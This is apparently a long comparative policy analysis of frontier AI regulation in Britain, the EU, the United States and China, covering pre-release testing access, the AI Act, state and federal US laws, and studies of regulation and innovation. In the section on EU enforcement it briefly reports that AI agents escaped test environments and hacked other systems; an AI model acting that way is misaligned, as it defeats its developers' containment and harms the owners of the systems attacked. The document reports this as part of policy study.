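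The point about copyright is also overstated, because copyright law does not ban training. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, explains that a developer needs permission to train on other people's material, but that infringement usually leads to a civil claim by the owners. In a case Breese describes, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training happened in Britain. Copyright law therefore works here like a rule about where models are trained, which a company can avoid by training abroad.

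A few weeks later Narayan's tone had changed. In a speech on 12 October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not rely on law alone. Narayan (2026) recounts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that Parliament passed early laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate in 1833. He used this history to argue for expert public institutions. It is a good argument for AISI, but unlike the factory inspectors, AISI has no law to enforce.

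### How AISI lost access to new models

AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of weaknesses in frontier models before release and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

That goodwill was not enough in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review frontier models in future, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry,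 2026). By 25 September there were reports that new OpenAI models would also be unavailable to the institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. The British government got this reversed in October after working with Washington, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Stan reports that Narayan was "very confident" about future access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 3 December the Foreign Office minister Chris Elmore confirmed in a written answer that AISI continues to test the most capable models before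 deployment (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*).

### Is dependence the limit on British regulation?

One reading of these events is that Britain has enough expertise to regulate frontier AI but depends too heavily on the United States to do so. The science committee warned in July that the country "may not be able to count on its allies" for important technologies, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. *Locked in*, a paper from the British think tank IPPR, considers it a realistic possibility that the UK will be unable to regulate AI on its own terms. Woodward and Rogoyski's warning about a sudden loss of access also supports this reading.

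September's events support part of this argument. AISI kept its expertise but could no longer examine the models it most needed to see, just as ENISA had lost its chance to examine Mythos in June. IPPR recommends that Britain pool its capabilities with other middle powers, because it is unlikely to control anything indispensable on its own.

It is less clear that dependence on American chips and models prevented a British law, and dependence alone can't explain why there isn't one. The EU is also dependent, but it has binding rules for frontier developers. So does South Korea, although it hardly enforces them yet. The EU's much larger market makes it harder for developers to stay away, but market size doesn't explain South Korea's rules, because South Korea has fewer people than Britain.

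A law requiring access might not have solved the problem in September, but it would have changed the developer's options. If the developer had been legally required to let AISI test a frontier model before selling it in Britain, then when the White House asked it to withhold the model from AISI, it would have had to refuse, delay the British release or break British law. Under the voluntary system, it could agree and still release the model in Britain. A British law can't compel the American government, but it can shift some of the harm from American restrictions onto the developer, which gives the developer a reason to argue against them.

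Such a law could also lead the developer to delay its British release, and hospitals, companies and the people who defend their computers would then have to wait for the model. A national programme could help by running open-weight models on the supercomputer during the delay. But the best closed models would still be unavailable, and Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, quoted by SC Media UK, describes the result as "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

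The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most developers of the most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction. It still lists ten gaps in British safety rules, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reports and no power to stop a deployment. Its proposals include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. If the committee is right, the government could do much more without first becoming independent of the United States.

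Some evidence also suggests that expertise has strengthened British policy. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited conversations with AISI when he warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. He asked the institute to publish its briefing and called for international agreement on four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The November Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier models and defending public services against cyberattacks. AISI has thus helped to put the danger on the government's agenda, but Burnham did not announce a frontier AI bill.

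### The European Union: the dispute over model rules in 2023

The best-documented example for the claim that sovereign AI programmes weaken regulation comes from the EU, where three governments openly opposed binding rules on models, and two of them had developers they wanted to support.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added rules for large general-purpose models, then commonly called foundation models. Its June 2023 version would have required every developer of such a model to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts.

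In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties. In a joint paper obtained by Reuters, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. They argued that the risks came from applications of AI, not from the underlying models. Their opposition put the whole act in doubt with only weeks left to finish the negotiations.

France had a clear interest in the outcome because Mistral AI, at seven months old, was already its best hope of competing with OpenAI. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, was an early shareholder in Mistral. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company, held shares in it and campaigned against strict rules for models. The government had also appointed O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, to its advisory committee on generative AI. Mensch argued publicly that the act should regulate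 the safety of products, as originally intended, rather than models.

This closely fits the theory of national champions. After negotiators reached a deal in December, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He was referring to an industry he hoped to build, so the case also suggests that a government can defend a developer's future business as strongly as its current business.

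Mistral's lobbying is only part of the explanation. Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha, but its digital minister, Volker Wissing, came from a liberal party that was sceptical of regulation in general. Italy had no comparable company to protect and still signed the paper. Many people with no stake in a developer also believed that lawmakers should regulate uses rather than technology, which had been the Commission's approach in 2021.

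### What survived in the AI Act

The three governments did not get their main demand, since the final act contains binding rules for models, but the act partly reflects most of their proposals.

| Proposal by France, Germany and Italy | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Self-regulation through codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
| No penalties at first | Fines, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
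| Published documentation for each model | Documentation duties for all general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open-weight ones |
| Regulation of applications instead of models | Risk assessments, evaluations and incident reports for models with systemic risk, normally those above 10²⁵ FLOP |

Whether the rules were weakened depends on which draft they are compared with. The final rules are narrower than Parliament's version, because only the most capable models have to undergo risk assessments, but much stricter than the Commission's first draft, which had no rules for models. Lancieri and colleagues conclude that Mistral achieved partial regulatory capture. This seems right, though it is impossible to know how much of the narrowing was due to Mistral and how much to the view that small developers should have fewer duties.

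Mistral did not stay below the threshold for long. In November 2023 its only released model had about 7 billion parameters and would have needed more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. By July 2024 the company had released Mistral Large 2, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold but well below the 10²⁶ in California's law.

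In February 2024, before the Parliament gave the act final approval, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included an investment of about €15 million. Several members of the Parliament were angry, because supporters of lighter rules had presented Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies. The investment was small and doesn't prove that Microsoft was behind Mistral's position. But the rules that Mistral opposed would also have applied to Microsoft's partner OpenAI, so an exemption justified as helping a European company could have helped its American competitors even more.

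The three governments had limited success partly because none of them could decide alone. The Parliament and other member states, most of which had no comparable developer, wanted binding rules. The French government would have met less resistance if it had been writing a purely national law. The EU case therefore suggests that a champion's influence depends partly on whether the legislature also represents places without one.

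### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU expanded its computing programme after agreeing the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. That November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to change several digital laws and delay parts of the AI Act. Parliament and the member states agreed on the AI changes in May 2026.

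This order fits the weakening claim, but the rules that were delayed do not fit it well. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as systems that select job applicants or assess borrowers. Most of these rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will follow in August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

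Delaying the high-risk rules would have been an odd way to protect the developers that might train models in the Commission's gigafactories, although they gain indirectly because their business customers have more time to prepare. The Commission's stated reason is at least as plausible as a wish to protect them. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply with the rules, so companies would have had to follow requirements whose details did not yet exist. Political pressure may still have affected how much extra time they got, since European industry wanted less regulation and the American government was criticising the EU's digital laws.

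In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined the heads of more than forty European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and those duties began on schedule a month later. Mistral signed the Code of Practice a week after asking for the pause. Mistral, a champion with close links to a large member state, therefore could not delay the rules that affected it most directly.

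### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on model developers. It can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with about $20,000 in South Korea. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

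By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Planned investigations might not lead to fines, so it is too early to call the EU's enforcement strict.

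The companies may have a legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents, but under the Commission's guidelines the duty to manage systemic risk lasts for a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. If the exemption did protect the companies, that would be due to the wording of the 2024 act, not leniency by the Commission.

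Like the South Korean ministry, the Commission both regulates and promotes AI. Its AI Office, which supervises model developers, belongs to the department that promotes European AI and funds its computing centres. Yet the Commission appears ready to investigate large developers, while the Korean ministry has put most investigations on hold, so a dual role alone evidently doesn't determine how strictly a body enforces its rules. The EU's law has been in force for longer, and its penalties are large enough to be worth pursuing.

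We also cannot tell from the planned investigations how the Commission would treat a European developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious targets because they disclosed serious incidents, but investigating them also does no harm to Europe's own AI industry. A comparable incident involving Mistral would be a better test, especially if the company were by then training its models in a data centre partly funded by the EU.

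## Case reports: the United States and China

American and Chinese rules apply directly to the companies that train the most capable models, and politicians in both countries treat AI as a competition with the other. If having a stake in AI makes a government regulate less, the effect should be easiest to find in these two countries. In the United States, opponents of regulation have cited this competition mainly to argue against state laws, because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law.

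### Competition with China and SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut down any model they controlled. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents and says Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it.

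In its letter against the bill, OpenAI argued that the federal government should write the rules for frontier AI because the technology was so important to American competitiveness and national security. Other opponents worried about rivals in general. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thought the bill put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk", a concern that applies to competition from Texas or London as much as from China.

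Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) doesn't mention China. Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also rejected the idea, close to OpenAI's position, that California has no role in regulating risks to national security.

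Newsom was worried about the bill's effect on Californian companies, but there is no record that fear of China decided his veto. Broadband Breakfast's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* reports that he had told a technology conference earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry".

His objection about size is hard to take entirely at face value, because a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Size was no better a guide to danger in 2025 than in 2024. The main change was that SB 53 required less of developers, which suggests that the burden on them mattered more to him than his message implied.

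### What California and New York passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 follows the report fairly closely and leaves out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill.

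SB 53 also contains a small public computing programme, which depends on funding from the legislature. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a cluster for researchers and start-ups. SB 1047 included CalCompute too, so the state's plan to build computing capacity can't explain why SB 53's rules were milder.

New York's RAISE Act became narrower after legislators passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

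Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the two states. Technology companies had also lobbied for changes, and the public record doesn't show how much the lobbying or the goal of a common standard influenced the outcome. Either way, California's milder law gave New York a model for weakening its own. Consistency between jurisdictions is useful to developers, but it can weaken later laws if the first one is light.

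### Federal attempts to block state laws

Federal pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Competition with China became a more prominent argument in the debate over pre-emption after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. In March, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve developers of state AI laws, citing the Chinese Communist Party's ambition to lead in AI by 2030.

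That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, with no accompanying federal safety rules. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that members of both parties opposed the ban and that the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters tried again in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, targeting the emerging rules in California and New York. The defence bill suited the claim that state laws were a security problem. But leading Republicans objected, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The governors of Florida and Arkansas wanted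 states to keep protecting consumers while there were no federal rules, and Senator Josh Hawley blamed industry lobbying for the revival. By early December Scalise had accepted that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In the memo creating the task force, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), the attorney general quoted the president's view that American AI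 companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) points out that Colorado's was the only state law the order mentioned. That law concerned discrimination by software used in areas such as mortgage lending, university admissions and hiring. When the federal government joined a lawsuit against it in April 2026, a Justice Department official argued that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. It is hard to see how checking a mortgage program for bias would help China overtake the best American models, so the dispute seems to be about something other than the race.

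Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had postponed it in August 2025, four months before the order. The states with frontier laws have not done the same, and Illinois has since enacted a frontier law too.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

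No federal statute overrides state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that by 29 November the administration had issued an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute. EPIC, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state law.

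Congress has therefore become the centre of the dispute. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked certain state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House offered to support laws on children's online safety, age verification and digital replicas in exchange for pre-emption.

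Obernolte and Trahan introduced a more developed bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would impose heavier duties than California does. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes yearly audits for large developers and continuous outside assessment for the largest. The assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to judge than whether a company followed its own procedures. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

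In return, states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Whether this would weaken regulation depends partly on the developer. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue that has spent $2 billion on AI development in the past three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, but would fall below California's revenue threshold of $500 million. A company with $600 million in revenue and $800 million in AI spending would exceed California's threshold but would not be a large developer under the Act.

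On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. This would remove much of the risk that a federal law would weaken state protections, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Deadlines for incident reports, such as New York's and California's, are easy to compare, but it is harder to rank a law with a short deadline and no audits against one with a long deadline and audits.

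The sponsors also appeal to American leadership. Obernolte argued that the act would "ensure the United States remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Politicians use this argument to support both a ban on state rules and a new federal regulator, so we can infer little from it about what they will do.

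The bill went to committee on the day it was introduced. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that in September some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. A law that simply blocks state rules therefore now looks less likely than one that sets a federal minimum.

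### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The best American evidence that fear of falling behind weakened a safety measure comes from an executive order on reviewing models before release. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced voluntary testing agreements with several developers. The president was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the president disliked "certain aspects" of the text, and that technology executives and Sacks, who had by then left his post, had reportedly called him. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the postponement to concerns about American competitiveness.

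Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, identifies two notable changes. The revision cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days in the May draft to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. It also gave a role in consultations to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs the programme that promotes American AI exports.

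Unlike the other American cases, this one has an earlier draft, a later text and a dated intervention with a reported reason. But it concerns a fairly modest measure. BGR doesn't list a change from compulsory to voluntary review, so the May draft was presumably voluntary as well.

The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in stages. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and repair weaknesses early.

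The 30-day period runs before a model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no separate wait before public release, although some accounts describe the 30 days that way. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Chatham House reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA to use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. The NSA would know better than most agencies what a dangerous model can do. But it also has a reason to want some software weaknesses kept secret, while hospitals and banks need them fixed. Its dual role differs from a ministry's because the conflict is between protecting the public and using the technology against other states.

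The government soon went beyond the voluntary scheme by issuing the June export directive against Anthropic and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI began with a limited release on 26 June and opened the model to the public on 9 July, after more testing. Hogue-Spears, in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, quotes a White House official who insisted that "no such permission is required or granted". Companies may not legally need permission, but after the directive few would want to refuse a request.

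### China's 2023 rules on generative AI

China has a clearer written procedure than the United States for releasing a model to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, was narrower than the draft in several places. It came out in July and took effect on 15 August.

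| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public in China | Services to the public in China, with research and internal use exempt |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service, before launch | Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Provider must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
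| Output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Users' identity | Provider must verify real names | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No separate fines, but penalties under existing laws, and possible suspension |

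Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. A fine of 100,000 yuan is about $14,000, which is negligible for a large company. Other Chinese laws already required many online services to verify identities. Nearly any popular chatbot can influence public opinion, so most still need an assessment. The research exemption matters more because it lets a company train and test a model of any size without filing anything under these rules.

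Two of the changes probably corrected mistakes. No developer can guarantee the truth of trillions of words of training text or of every answer a model gives, so the draft, read strictly, would have banned the technology.

But there is also evidence that industrial policy influenced the text. On 28 April, between the draft and the final rules, the Politburo, the Communist Party's central decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general AI as well as its risks. The CAC published the draft alone, but seven bodies issued the final rules. They included the ministries for science and for industry and the state planning commission, which are responsible for building the industry. The final rules were lighter than the draft and added clauses encouraging shared computing power and public training data. It is not clear which changes the ministries and the commission asked for.

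At least one change went the other way. A new article lets the authorities block foreign services that break the rules, which protects political control and shields domestic companies from competition.

### Angela Zhang's argument

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, gives the fullest account of why China might regulate AI leniently. Zhang argues that observers focus too much on how restrictive the rules look. The state wants the industry to grow, so it also uses legislation to signal support to companies and to coordinate ministries, local governments and investors. Zhang thinks the rules offer the public little real protection. This leniency may give Chinese companies a temporary advantage, but it leaves regulators less prepared if AI starts to cause serious accidents.

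The state's stake in some AI developers is easy to document. In March 2025 Z.ai, then usually called Zhipu, raised money from investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A local official whose city owns part of a developer has a reason to want it to succeed.

The registration system is the most obvious evidence against Zhang. According to Hogue-Spears, 346 services had filed with the CAC by April 2025. A technical standard published in 2024 describes much of the assessment. A provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a list of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a list of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

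This is a real burden, and American and European developers face no equivalent. Since September 2025 Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated content. But much of the testing concerns political and other forbidden content, so it shows that the state is strict where its own authority is at stake, not that it is strict about biological weapons or loss of control. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* notes that the government does not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities, and that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 without any visible scrutiny. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is not binding.

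Zhang's argument holds up fairly well for the dangers that frontier laws address, but badly for political content. The state's stake may explain the light rules on catastrophic risk, but there are other explanations. Chinese models were behind American ones until recently, so officials may have thought the danger was still some way off. A ChinaTalk contributor adds that nearly everyone with the expertise to brief the government has an interest in the AI race.

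### When models become strategic assets

In 2026 both governments began to treat the best models as assets to protect. In April China's state planning commission ordered Meta to undo its roughly $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Hogue-Spears reports that the Ministry of Commerce discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the talks included models the companies had not yet released.

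Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights that month despite these talks. Open models are one of China's best ways of winning foreign users. ChinaTalk's contributors gave estimates ranging from 10% to 45% for the chance that Beijing would keep a model as capable as Mythos for itself.

The worked example in the theory section, where strict rules put the industry's value V at risk, helps to explain the change. Limiting foreign access protects V because it keeps a rival from getting the model. As V rises, a government therefore has more reason both to loosen rules that slow its developers and to tighten rules on who may use what they make. The American government did both in June 2026, when it shortened its proposed review from 90 days to 30 and cut off foreigners' access ten days later.

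Security concerns can therefore reverse the weakening effect, but the new controls may differ from those a safety regulator would have chosen. One test is whether a rule helps residents whom a domestic model might harm. California's incident reports would help them, because officials can use the reports to learn what has gone wrong. The Manus order would not, since it concerned only who may own the company. Limits on foreign access to Chinese models would do little for people in China if the same models remained freely available there.

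American security policy can work against public protection. Chatham House describes a directive of 5 June 2026 that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that restrict how the government uses their technology. It penalises developers for limits that a cautious regulator might have wanted, such as Anthropic's on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Other measures serve both purposes. The delay to GPT-5.6 applied to Americans as well as foreigners, and it gave testers and the operators of important systems time to prepare. Hogue-Spears thinks China could make a similar change without a new law, by adding tests for hacking ability to the assessment that companies already undergo. If security concerns led Beijing to require those tests before a model's release inside China, the rule would also protect the public, whereas testing only models bound for export would mainly protect China's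 lead.

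## Statistical studies of regulation, investment and innovation

Opponents of California's SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act warned that strict rules would drive away companies and investment. Economists have tested similar warnings using records of patents, new companies, venture-capital deals and data centres. These studies examine how laws affect industry, so they are relevant to the relocation claim but provide little evidence on the weakening claim.

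### How the comparisons work

Both of the main methods try to fill in the missing comparison case, a regulated place as it would have been without the law. Difference-in-differences does this by subtracting the change in a place that didn't pass the law:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

If the number of new companies rises by 40 in the EU and by 30 in the United States, the method's estimate of the law's effect is the difference, 10. This estimate is right only if the number would have changed by the same amount in both places without the law.

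A synthetic control is useful when no single country is similar enough to the EU to serve as a comparison. The researcher finds a weighted average of other countries that closely tracked the EU before the law, then measures how far the EU departs from that average afterwards. To judge whether the departure is unusual, the researcher repeats the exercise for each of the other countries as if it had passed the law.

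### Patents and research spending

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, examine the AI Act, the Green Deal on climate and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which became enforceable in May 2018. Their main source is a set of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, about 102,000 of which concern core AI methods such as neural networks. They also use national figures on research spending. These are their results for AI and privacy:

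| Measure | Periods compared | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI patents | 2016–20 average and 2021 | +97.9% | +78.6% |
| Core AI patents, "high quality" only | 2016–20 average and 2021 | +126.7% | +104.9% |
| Privacy patents | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +22.6% | +47.4% |
| Privacy patents, "high quality" only | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | +70.9% | +44.2% |
| Research spending as a share of GDP | 2018–20 and 2021–23 | +4.4% | +10.5% |

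Tomić and Dragičević conclude that European innovation did not fall in absolute terms after any of the laws, and that the EU outperformed the United States in AI. The table supports the first conclusion, but the second is much less certain.

The AI comparison covers only one year after the European Commission proposed the act in April 2021. Many of the patents filed that year must describe research that began earlier, and the act didn't become law until 2024. The baseline is an average centred on 2018, so steady annual growth of about 26% in European AI patents and about 21% in American ones would produce roughly the figures in the table, with no change in 2021. AI patents in the rest of the world grew by 102.3%, slightly faster than in the EU.

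The "high quality" filter favours Europe. It keeps patents whose applicants come from more than one country or whose inventors live in at least three countries. A team in Paris, Brussels and Cologne passes, while one in Boston, Austin and Seattle doesn't. The filter may therefore measure how often people work across borders, which is easier in a union of small countries. This matters most for privacy patents, where applying the filter moves the EU from behind to ahead.

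Their synthetic control avoids some of these problems. For AI, the United States makes up about half of the comparison, and Britain, South Korea and Switzerland make up the rest. The AI share of European patents ended up 3.8 percentage points higher than in the synthetic control, but this result ranked seventh among the twelve places tested. That gives a p-value of 0.583 (7/12), so chance alone could easily produce such a difference. With only twelve places, even the most extreme result would have had a p-value of 0.083, so the test could not have met the usual 5% standard. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that one year of data prevents stronger claims.

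They also ask why the EU spends a smaller share of its GDP on research than the United States does. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimate how much of the gap each of six factors explains. Regulatory stringency accounts for 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0% to +9.7%, so the data are consistent with no effect. Fragmented capital markets account for 51%, the mix of industries for 48% and public research spending for 34%. The six shares add up to about 155% because the factors overlap.

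Stringency is measured by the OECD's index of product-market regulation, which covers areas such as state ownership and barriers to starting a business. A country could therefore pass the world's strictest frontier AI law without changing its score. Even a small share of the gap can also be a large sum. The gap was 1.40% of GDP in 2023, so the top of the interval would be about 0.14% of GDP, or more than €20 billion a year in an economy of around €17 trillion.

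Tomić and Dragičević examine the claim that Europe loses its talent to America by comparing where the inventors of AI patents live with where the applicants, usually their employers, are based. In 2022, American residents invented the equivalent of 98.3 patents for European applicants, and European residents invented 76.6 for American ones. A patent with several inventors counts as a fraction for each. They interpret this as a net flow of talent to Europe.

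The patent surplus is more likely to reflect how companies organise themselves than the movement of researchers. If a German firm runs a laboratory in New Jersey, its American staff appear as American inventors with a European applicant, although nobody has moved. A French researcher who has emigrated to California and works for an American company counts as an American inventor with an American applicant, so the test misses the emigrants it is meant to count. The surplus also fell from 47.4 patents in 2018 to 21.7 in 2022, a trend unfavourable to Europe even if one accepts the test.

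EU spending on AI and EU rules for AI grew together so closely (with a correlation above 0.95) that Tomić and Dragičević couldn't separate their effects. They attribute the AI result to both together, so subsidies could have hidden a loss caused by regulation. The correlation is also slight evidence against the claim that sovereign AI programmes weaken regulation, since rules increased along with public spending, but it covers only one jurisdiction over a few years.

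### New AI companies after April 2021

In a December 2025 thesis, two students in Milan reported a less favourable result for the AI Act. They took data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023 from Crunchbase, a commercial company database, and compared the EU with the United States before and after the Act was proposed in April 2021. After the proposal, the EU produced significantly fewer new AI companies relative to the United States. The result held in several further checks, including some that included the rest of the world.

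This is consistent with the patent figures. Large companies file many of the patents, and they can spread legal fees over thousands of products, whereas a founder with four employees can't and may respond to an uncertain law by starting a different kind of company.

But the American boom in generative AI could produce the same result. If, to use invented numbers, the EU had 100 new AI companies a year both before and after the proposal, while the American number rose from 200 to 260, the method would show a relative fall of 30 percentage points even though the European number had not changed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the last 13 of the 32 months after the proposal fall within the boom. After ChatGPT's release, the number of new companies in industries heavily exposed to generative AI rose by about 20% relative to other industries. If the boom was stronger in America, where most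 of the leading developers and investors are, the American and European numbers would have diverged without any law.

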